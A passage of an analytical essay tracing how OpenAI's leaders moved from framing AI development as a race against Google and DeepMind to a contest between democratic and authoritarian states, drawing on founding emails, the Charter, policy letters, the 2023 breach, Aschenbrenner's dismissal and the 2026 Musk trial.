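# How OpenAI came to describe AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism

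## OpenAI, its rivals and the terms of the argument

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. More than 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT every week, according to *Sam Altman专访* (2026), an account of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive by the Chinese business site Huxiu. The founders started OpenAI in 2015 largely because they wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before Google did, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's leaders were describing a different contest to the public and the US government, between America and its allies and authoritarian governments, above all China's.

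OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed donors who had committed $1 billion (OpenAI, 2015). Within about two years its leaders had concluded that they would need billions more for computing power. In March 2019 they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The cap is now gone, and under the October 2025 arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors hold ordinary stock in a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that corporation's board and owns 26% of it, and Microsoft owns roughly 27%. When OpenAI's leaders said in 2015 that the right people should build AGI first, they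 had no shareholders who stood to gain from the claim, as they have had since 2019.

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, while running the startup investor Y Combinator, and is now its chief executive. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman until February 2018, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and then sued OpenAI. Greg Brockman left the payments company Stripe to become OpenAI's first chief technology officer and is now its president. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, directed OpenAI's research and later became chief scientist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager who worked on preventing harm from future AI, warned the board about Chinese espionage and lost his job in the spring of 2024. Christopher Lehane, the vice president for global affairs, signed OpenAI's 2025 policy proposals to Washington.

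Three other organisations recur in this account. Demis Hassabis co-founded the research lab DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and he now leads it as Google DeepMind. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success is probably one of the major reasons OpenAI exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an American competitor founded by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who runs it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, claims to have developed its R1 model for a small fraction of what OpenAI spends.

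### Basic terms

Much of the argument concerns what a rival could steal or copy and what a government could withhold. Training a model produces an enormous list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copied the weights behind ChatGPT could run the system on other machines without paying for the training. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took design details from an employee forum, but never reached the systems where the company builds and houses its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

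Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot recall once they have been downloaded. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight models in years according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026). Chinese labs release them too, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the alarm in Washington when one such model, Kimi K3, reached frontier-level performance.

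A developer without access to a model's weights can still train another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. A firm might put a few million questions to ChatGPT, collect the replies and train a smaller model to imitate them. This can cheaply give the smaller model much of ChatGPT's ability.

Export controls limit which countries may buy a technology, and the standard example in this dispute is the US restriction on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. Customs officers can't stop a file the way they can stop a crate of chips, and Altman made roughly this point in the 2026 interview. Huxiu reports him saying that model weights travel over networks, so blocking hardware alone won't settle the long-run geopolitical problem.

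Under federal preemption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress passed such a law for AI safety, a developer in California might no longer have to obey the state's rules.

OpenAI chose the labels "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI" for its own purposes. It uses "democratic AI" for AI that the US and its allies build on principles the company lists, and "authoritarian AI" for AI that governments such as China's lead and use to hold or extend their power. Ma (2024) reports in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* that Altman allowed "no third option" in his July 2024 op-ed. Lehane defined the terms more fully in a March 2025 letter to the White House's science and technology office. The principles listed there include fair competition in a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct the tools within common technical standards, and a bar on governments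 using AI to control their citizens or coerce other states (OpenAI, 2025).

Lehane presented that list as partial, so its gaps may not mean much, but none of the three principles gives voters a say over what AI companies build. The bar on amassing power applies to governments, whereas in 2015 the founders had worried about a company doing so. The letter also uses the shorthand CCP, for the Chinese Communist Party, and PRC, for the People's Republic of China. Lehane switched freely between the party, the state and Chinese firms, which is fair only to the extent that the party directs those firms.

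### Five questions to put to each document

The evidence that OpenAI changed rivals comes from private emails, a staff memo, an op-ed, policy submissions and commercial deals. These were written for such different readers that comparing their wording alone would be misleading, and the same five questions need to be answered for each.

1. Who is the named rival? That is the company, person or state that the author says must not be the first to build or control advanced AI. There can be more than one. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman were worried about Hassabis and about Musk, to whom they were writing.

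2. What harm does the author fear? It might be one man ruling through AGI, a foreign government stealing secrets, or labs hurrying so much that they neglect safety. These fears pull against each other, since spending heavily to outrun a foreign state also makes everyone hurry.

3. What remedy does the author seek? It helps to ask whether the author would have wanted the same thing with a different rival in the sentence. Sutskever wanted far more computing hardware in July 2017, partly to stand nearly level with Google. Lehane wanted government help in building data centres in March 2025, to compete with China.

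4. Who is the audience? Altman named Google when he wrote privately to Musk in May 2015, in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records. The public announcement that December named no rival at all. Lehane's letter to the Trump administration opens with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders. Private emails are probably the more candid source, but the surviving ones reached the public through a lawsuit, and OpenAI (2024) published its own selection in order to answer Musk.

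5. What evidence does the author offer? The year 2030 is a good test. Musk forwarded a news article in July 2017 about China's plan to lead the world in AI by then, and both Altman's op-ed and Lehane's letter relied on the same target date. A government's published plan is decent evidence of what it wants. It is much weaker evidence of what it will manage.

### Races between companies and races between states

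OpenAI has used "race" to mean two things. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it said it would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values "to avoid a competitive race" between laboratories, because such a race would make safety hard to prioritise. In the Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals that Lehane signed in early 2025, OpenAI (2025) called AI "a race America can and must win". This race was between countries, and the danger was that America would come second. The remedy was to go faster, which is close to the opposite of what OpenAI advised in 2019.

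Google competes with OpenAI in the race between companies, but the two are on the same side in the race between states. Google and Anthropic both sounded like OpenAI in the spring of 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* describes how Anthropic joined OpenAI in warning about the Chinese lab.

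Some researchers think the only real race to AGI is between companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that these companies are mostly headquartered in the US and are competing with each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case, but it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is hardly independent support. Chinese companies do compete with American ones, and The New York Times was already reporting in July 2024 that they had systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. The critics dispute that this competition shows the Chinese state is racing for dominance through AGI.

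The copyright section of Lehane's March 2025 letter shifts from competition between companies to competition between countries without marking the change. Lehane wanted American law to keep treating the training of AI on copyrighted works as fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over such training. If the PRC's developers have unrestricted access to data and American companies do not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over", and it began the next sentence with "America loses".

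Getting from the first to the second requires at least three more claims. One is that losing in court would cut American labs off from the data, when it might only require them to buy licences. Another is that the extra data would be enough to decide who leads. The third is that a lead for Chinese developers would amount to a defeat for the United States as a country. Lehane offered some support for the last two, citing DeepSeek's rapid progress and China's state backing of critical industries. He offered none for the claim about losing access to data, not even a guess at what licences would cost, although OpenAI had the most at stake in that claim.

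It is sometimes reasonable to infer that what harms AI companies harms the country. Nearly all of America's advanced AI capacity is in private companies, so a rule that crippled them all would weaken the country too. The inference looks much weaker when only one firm would lose. In its December 2024 reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI told him to compete "in the marketplace rather than the courtroom" and added that the US must remain the global leader in AI. But Musk's xAI is also American. If the court had weakened OpenAI and its customers had moved to xAI, the United States would have led just as before.

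### Timeline

- 25 May 2015: Altman emails Musk that someone other than Google should develop AI first.
- 11 December 2015: Altman, Musk and their colleagues announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- 21 July 2017: Musk sends Brockman and Sutskever an article on China's AI plan and calls it perhaps "another reason to change course".
- 20 September 2017: Sutskever and Brockman tell Musk that his terms could let him become a dictator through AGI.
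- February 2018: Musk resigns as co-chair.
- 11 March 2019: OpenAI announces its capped-profit company.
- Early 2023: a hacker takes design details from OpenAI's internal messaging; executives tell the staff in April but not the public or the FBI.
- Spring 2024: OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner, who says the motive was political; the company denies that his security warnings led to it.
- 25 July 2024: the Washington Post publishes Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI, a date that GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* supplies.
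- 13 January 2025: OpenAI releases its Economic Blueprint.
- 13 March 2025: Lehane sends the White House science office OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan.
- 7 May 2025: the company launches OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI (2025) describes as help for governments that want to build on "democratic AI rails"; its first partnership is with the United Arab Emirates.
- July 2026: Altman renews his case for spreading democratic AI, while Amodei calls for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation.
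- October 2026: Huxiu publishes its account of Altman's interview with Politico, in which he rejects the idea of one San Francisco lab controlling the technology and handing out its benefits.

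## Google as the rival in OpenAI's founding years, 2015 to 2018

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers and give the technology to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' published messages on the forum LessWrong, includes the exchange.

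Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google. His argument requires only that nobody can stop AI and that whoever is likely to build it first is a worse choice than the people making the argument. The reasoning would have been just as good if he had named China instead of Google.

On 24 June Altman gave part of the reason he had earlier left out. He wanted the project to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. This suggests that he objected to a single company holding the technology, whatever he thought of Google in particular. But his plan shared control rather narrowly. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft,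 the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

By November the founders were deciding how much of this to make public. Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He thought this was also the best way for it to become a leading research institution. Musk told Brockman to announce a funding pledge of $1 billion instead of $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In early December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraph, in which both warned against concentrated power without saying who might concentrate it.

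By the day it launched, OpenAI was already competing with Google for staff. Altman told Musk on 11 December that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recalled that the company gave everyone an extra $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each person to promise to ignore any counteroffer. In these few weeks, the threat from Google was that it could outbid OpenAI for perhaps a dozen people, a much more ordinary threat than the one Musk would soon describe.

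### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk's fear centred on DeepMind and its head, Hassabis. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Musk had suggested calling the new organisation "Freemind" to contrast with DeepMind. In February 2016 he told the other founders that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. Sutskever, who had come from Google and knew the research far better, answered that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Musk said in the same exchange that he preferred to overestimate competitors, so he may have given his estimate partly to hurry everyone up.

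Three days later, in a discussion of pay, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the lab won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that anyone at DeepMind held such a philosophy. In April he expressed the same worry more generally in a draft reply to a New York Times reporter. He wrote that it was wise to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

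Musk had also fallen out with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In a deposition of September 2025, he said that hiring Sutskever away from Google had ended their friendship and that Page had not spoken to him since. He later testified at trial that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). If Page really thought it unfair to favour humans, Musk had a better reason to distrust Google with AGI than any in his emails about Hassabis. But this account comes from Musk, who gave it in court while suing OpenAI, the company he had left.

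The founders wanted to counter one powerful lab with many capable ones. When a Wired fact-checker sent him questions in March 2016, Brockman wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Sutskever had already seen a problem with this in January, when Musk forwarded him a critic's email linking to an essay that argued open publication could be dangerous. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and a system improved very suddenly once it worked at all, then publishing everything would help whoever was unscrupulous and had the most hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

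The founders thought openness was useful against Google in the short run and possibly disastrous later. They hadn't said whether the unscrupulous actor with the hardware might be a company or a government, and their reason for secrecy would have been the same either way.

### The "AGI dictatorship" argument

In 2017 the founders decided that they couldn't raise enough in donations to compete with Google. Sutskever estimated in July that Google Brain, a separate research group inside Google, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. He also suggested getting exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting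 the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This aim seems inconsistent with the founders' fear of one lab getting far ahead, unless they were confident that their own lab would behave better.

Whether OpenAI would behave better than Google depended on who controlled it. The founders agreed in the summer of 2017 to create a for-profit company and spent the next six weeks negotiating its terms. In late August, Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between for Musk and OpenAI, took notes on a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They could accept Musk having nearly full control for the first two or three years. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called the notes "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage Brockman and Sutskever to start a company.

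On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control", but said this would change quickly. He would appoint four directors, and the board would grow to twelve or sixteen members. At sixteen, he would have a quarter of the influence, the least he'd be comfortable with. Zilis and Brockman had meanwhile been discussing a Musk shareholding of 50 to 60%, and OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. His control was temporary on paper, but the danger was that he could have used it early on to stop the promised dilution.

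Sutskever and Brockman set out their objection on 20 September in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but his behaviour in the negotiation had persuaded them that control mattered a great deal to him. For example, he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was really on track to AGI.

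They then applied Musk's fear about Hassabis to Musk himself. They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator" if Musk chose to, especially when they could design one that ruled this out.

I think the important words are "if he chose to", because they make the argument independent of anyone's character.

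Sutskever and Brockman objected that nobody could stop Musk if he became a tyrant. They raised concerns about Altman in the same email, telling him that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wondered how AGI connected to his "political goals". Musk replied that afternoon that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but two days later he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Sutskever and Brockman and found their messaging childish. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this struggle.

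By September 2017, OpenAI's founders already feared that Google, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis or their own largest backer, Elon Musk, would gain control of AGI and that nobody could check that control.

### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Witnesses described parts of the 2017 negotiation. Altman testified that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman testified that Musk wanted unilateral control and a majority stake. *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Brockman also said Musk accepted the need for a for-profit company, so that OpenAI could raise billions to compete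 with DeepMind and beat Hassabis, whom Musk disliked.

Both men had a lot to lose. Brockman acknowledged on the stand that his stake in OpenAI might be worth more than $20 billion, Axios reported. Their testimony about control matches what Brockman and Sutskever wrote at the time, when neither could have been preparing for this trial, but the story about Musk's children rests on memory.

The documents released for the case also show how personal the fear of Hassabis had become. On 16 February 2018, days before Musk left the board, Zilis told him there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully and suggested talking by phone, so the written exchange ends there. That December he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of staying relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He added that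 humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands. The name is missing from the copy OpenAI published in 2024, but PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes the court's copy, which includes the name "Demis".

The evidence for Google's lead is stronger than the evidence for Hassabis's ambitions. In a deposition that PC Gamer also quotes, a lawyer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether Google had dominated machine learning in about 2015, and he agreed that it had. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. OpenAI was even running its computing on Google's machines in December 2018, when Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move it to Microsoft.

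On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors in Musk's lawsuit found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury's role was advisory, but DW reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

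Musk was still giving the same account of why OpenAI exists in July 2026, when he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed it to offset Google's near-total control of AI. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) also reports his view that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow.

### A reply from DeepMind

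Nando de Freitas, who spent more than a decade at DeepMind and reported directly to Hassabis, read the emails when they came out in November 2024. In a statement reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), he called most of what they contained about the lab "absolute rubbish". He wrote that he and his colleagues "were simply scientists" trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. He said they had opened their labs to these people, especially Musk, who had abused that openness. He thought the public should make the decisions about AI, not "a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists".

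De Freitas had more inside knowledge of DeepMind than anyone writing about its "philosophy" in 2016, but he was also defending his own former work and his former boss. When he wrote, he was a vice president at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft was OpenAI's most important partner, so he had no obvious commercial reason to side with DeepMind against OpenAI.

De Freitas's reply is strong against Musk's version of the fear, because Musk accused DeepMind of planning domination without offering evidence. It is weaker against the version in "Honest Thoughts", where Sutskever and Brockman asked who could stop the person in charge. A lab full of well-meaning scientists can still belong to a company whose owners make the final decisions. To answer that concern, de Freitas would have had to describe what limited Google's control over DeepMind. But the founders hadn't examined those limits either, at least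 in the emails that became public. They assumed the worst about Hassabis, even though they scrutinised Musk's proposed voting rights seat by seat.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In January 2018, Musk said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy agreed that it couldn't raise enough money to compete with Google, an $800 billion company. He added that OpenAI's open research might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Both thought OpenAI's best chance was to attach itself to Tesla.

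Brockman replied that night that he wanted a major expansion too, but he thought OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". Keeping it partly meant putting more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that OpenAI would not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. The phrase was a Cold War slogan for the view that living under communism was preferable to dying in a nuclear war. He presumably meant it as an analogy, with Google in place of the communists. The slogan is striking in hindsight because OpenAI, where Brockman later became president, would tell Washington in 2025 that America must win.

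OpenAI turned this outlook into a commitment in its Charter, a statement of its principles. Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April 2018 and planned to release it the following week. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years".

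Suppose DeepMind had announced in 2020 that it expected to reach AGI within two years, and OpenAI's leaders thought it more likely than not to succeed. They would then have had to decide whether DeepMind was value-aligned and safety-conscious. If they decided it was, the Charter would have committed OpenAI to stop building a competing system and help DeepMind. If they decided it wasn't, the Charter would not have limited how hard they competed.

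The commitment therefore depends on OpenAI's own judgement of a competitor, which no outside party would check. In private emails seven months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had agreed that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, and it's hard to see how they could have called his project value-aligned while they believed that. The draft also said that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which usually means taking part in the race.

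The draft names no country or company. In it, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and spoke of creating a global community to deal with AGI's challenges. Read literally, the promise to assist another project would have covered a careful one in Beijing as well as one in London. In 2019 OpenAI renewed the promise by offering to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if its investors got nothing.

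### Governments in the private discussions

Musk had raised the subject of China by then. On 21 July 2017 he forwarded the article on Beijing's 2030 plan, writing "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and adding that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He thought OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and later become a "Government project". He put two question marks in place of a date for the last step, and the next part of his email is blacked out.

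Musk was describing China here as a thief, not as a competitor that might reach AGI first. The move toward a for-profit was also under way before he read the article. He had told Brockman on 13 July that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, and on 20 July Sutskever listed designing the for-profit among the team's next tasks. The founders wanted the company because they needed money to keep up with Google, and China became an additional argument for it on 21 July.

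That same year, an idea apparently circulated at OpenAI to fund AGI by having the American, Chinese and Russian governments bid against each other to buy it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's leaders had once planned to do this. His account was second-hand. Al-Sibai reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that Aschenbrenner had heard about the plan "from multiple people". OpenAI told Business Insider that it disagreed with his characterisation of its work, but did not specifically address the bidding war.

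More detail emerged in April 2026. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* and Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* both summarised an investigation by The New Yorker, so they count as one source. Both report that the policy adviser Page Hedley had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race, including, according to Landymore, an international body for cooperation on safety. They say Brockman instead proposed that OpenAI make money by playing powers such as China and Russia against each other. Staff called this the "countries plan". According to Hedley, its premise combined the idea that AGI might be the most destructive technology ever invented with the question "what if we sold it to Putin?", and the leaders did not dispute that premise.

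Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off because each party acts in its own interest. Every government might prefer that nobody paid for AGI, but a government that thought its enemies were paying would have to pay too. Clark said this made refusing to fund OpenAI "kind of dangerous". OpenAI's leaders reportedly dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting.

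OpenAI called this account "ridiculous". It told The New Yorker that nobody had taken such a plan seriously, and that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks for encouraging cooperation between nations. Some caution is warranted because Clark now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor. But two named former employees support the account, as do documents that The New Yorker says it reviewed and Aschenbrenner's earlier version, although he may have been repeating the same people's memories. OpenAI also concedes that some discussion took place. Brockman probably did raise the idea of governments bidding, but it is much less certain that the idea ever became a settled plan.

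If the accounts are right, OpenAI's leaders were willing to see China as a customer in 2017. But Landymore also reports that Altman began telling US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he reportedly said, "I've heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

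OpenAI used the word "ridiculous" about the countries plan, and neither outlet reports a response from the company to the claim about China. The evidence against Altman here is thin, because it consists of what officials told one magazine about conversations several years earlier. Other facts make the claim more believable. Brockman was writing about a future "Government project" in July 2017, and the founders badly needed billions of dollars. Altman had also used the phrase "Manhattan Project" in 2015 to describe what he wanted to build.

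China had published a plan for 2030, which OpenAI later summarised as covering agriculture, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance. A public plan to lead an industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI, so Altman would have needed separate evidence of such a programme, which the official said he never gave.

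## Fears of Chinese espionage inside OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

Musk warned in 2017 that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Early in 2023, a hacker obtained some of it. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private individual, and nobody has publicly attributed the intrusion to China. It still contributed to an argument about Chinese spying inside the company, more than a year before Altman wrote about China in the Washington Post.

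### The 2023 breach

The hacker took design details from an employee forum but didn't reach the models. The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, attributed this to two anonymous people who knew about the incident.

Executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They chose not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI or any other police agency. They thought the hacker was a private person, knew of no link to any foreign state, and so saw no threat to national security. The public learned of the breach on 4 July 2024, about fifteen months after the staff did (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*).

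The executives' reason for not telling the public makes sense for a privacy breach but doesn't fit this breach very well. The details of how OpenAI's systems worked belonged to OpenAI, so a thief could have taken the most valuable ones without touching any customer's data. Their reason for not calling the FBI depends on knowing who the hacker was, and the FBI was better placed than a startup to find out. They may well still have been right about the hacker, and no public evidence contradicts them.

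Afterwards, some employees feared that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology. If one person acting alone could read the forum, a state intelligence service presumably could too. That is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's defences in 2023, but it is not evidence that a Chinese agency had tried to breach them.

### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. He gave his account of the dispute in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 podcast interview. In 2023, he said, he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly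 told him it was helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

Aschenbrenner said that days later, the leadership made it very clear they were unhappy that he had shared the memo. The board had apparently been pressing them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it, and the person who dealt with him said that worrying about CCP espionage was "racist" and "unconstructive". Aschenbrenner admitted that he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic.

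The Times identified the incident as the early 2023 hack, but the dates are hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he lost his job just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee's first shares vest, usually after a year. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. If his cliff came after the usual year, he joined in about the spring of 2023 and is unlikely to have written a memo some weeks before a hack that the staff heard about that April. He might have joined earlier, had a longer cliff, or meant another incident. He doesn't name the hack in the interview, but the Times had sources who knew about the breach, so its identification is some evidence that he meant the hack. By his own account, he wrote the memo before the incident, so the incident can't have given him the idea that China might steal from OpenAI.

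There is fairly good evidence that Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about foreign theft. He says so, the Times reported it, and an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that he had raised concerns. The only evidence for the remark about racism is his own account. The remark could have had an innocent motive, such as a worry in human resources that a memo about Chinese spies would lead managers to suspect Chinese colleagues. Whether the memo justified that worry depends on its wording, which neither side appears to have published.

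### Two accounts of the dismissal

*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner told Patel he thought this referred to a planning document he wrote in 2023 about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said people at OpenAI did this all the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for superalignment.

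He also described the questioning that led up to this. A lawyer asked him how much security AGI would need, whether the government should be involved, whether his team was loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Nearly all the staff had signed a letter telling the board to resign, but Aschenbrenner had not. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received his document, and objected that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

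His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." When Patel pressed him, he said the company meant the warning he had already received for sharing the memo.

OpenAI has said far less. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. A month earlier, OpenAI had not replied to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, was highly critical of the company but reminded readers that they had heard only one side.

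Bourgeois and Aschenbrenner could both be telling the truth. OpenAI might have accepted Aschenbrenner's concerns but objected to his bypassing his managers to take them to directors. If it then treated the planning document as a second offence, sending the memo contributed to his dismissal even though its content didn't. The more direct disagreement is about whether sharing the planning document was a leak. Reports of the allegation also differ. Morris cites The Information for a claim that Aschenbrenner leaked to journalists, while Aschenbrenner mentions only researchers.

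There are reasons to discount Aschenbrenner's account somewhat. Patel introduced him as a friend, and the interview accompanied the launch of an essay series and an investment firm, both built on his forecasts about AGI. He stood to benefit from a story in which he was punished for being right. Goldman also found former colleagues who remembered him as abrasive or careless. Two people said they had overheard him tell the head of another AI company how many graphics processors OpenAI owned. He and the other executive both denied it, and the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal. But Aschenbrenner also says he turned down close to $1 million in equity because accepting it required signing an exit agreement. If so, he is less likely to have made up his account.

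### What a thief would gain

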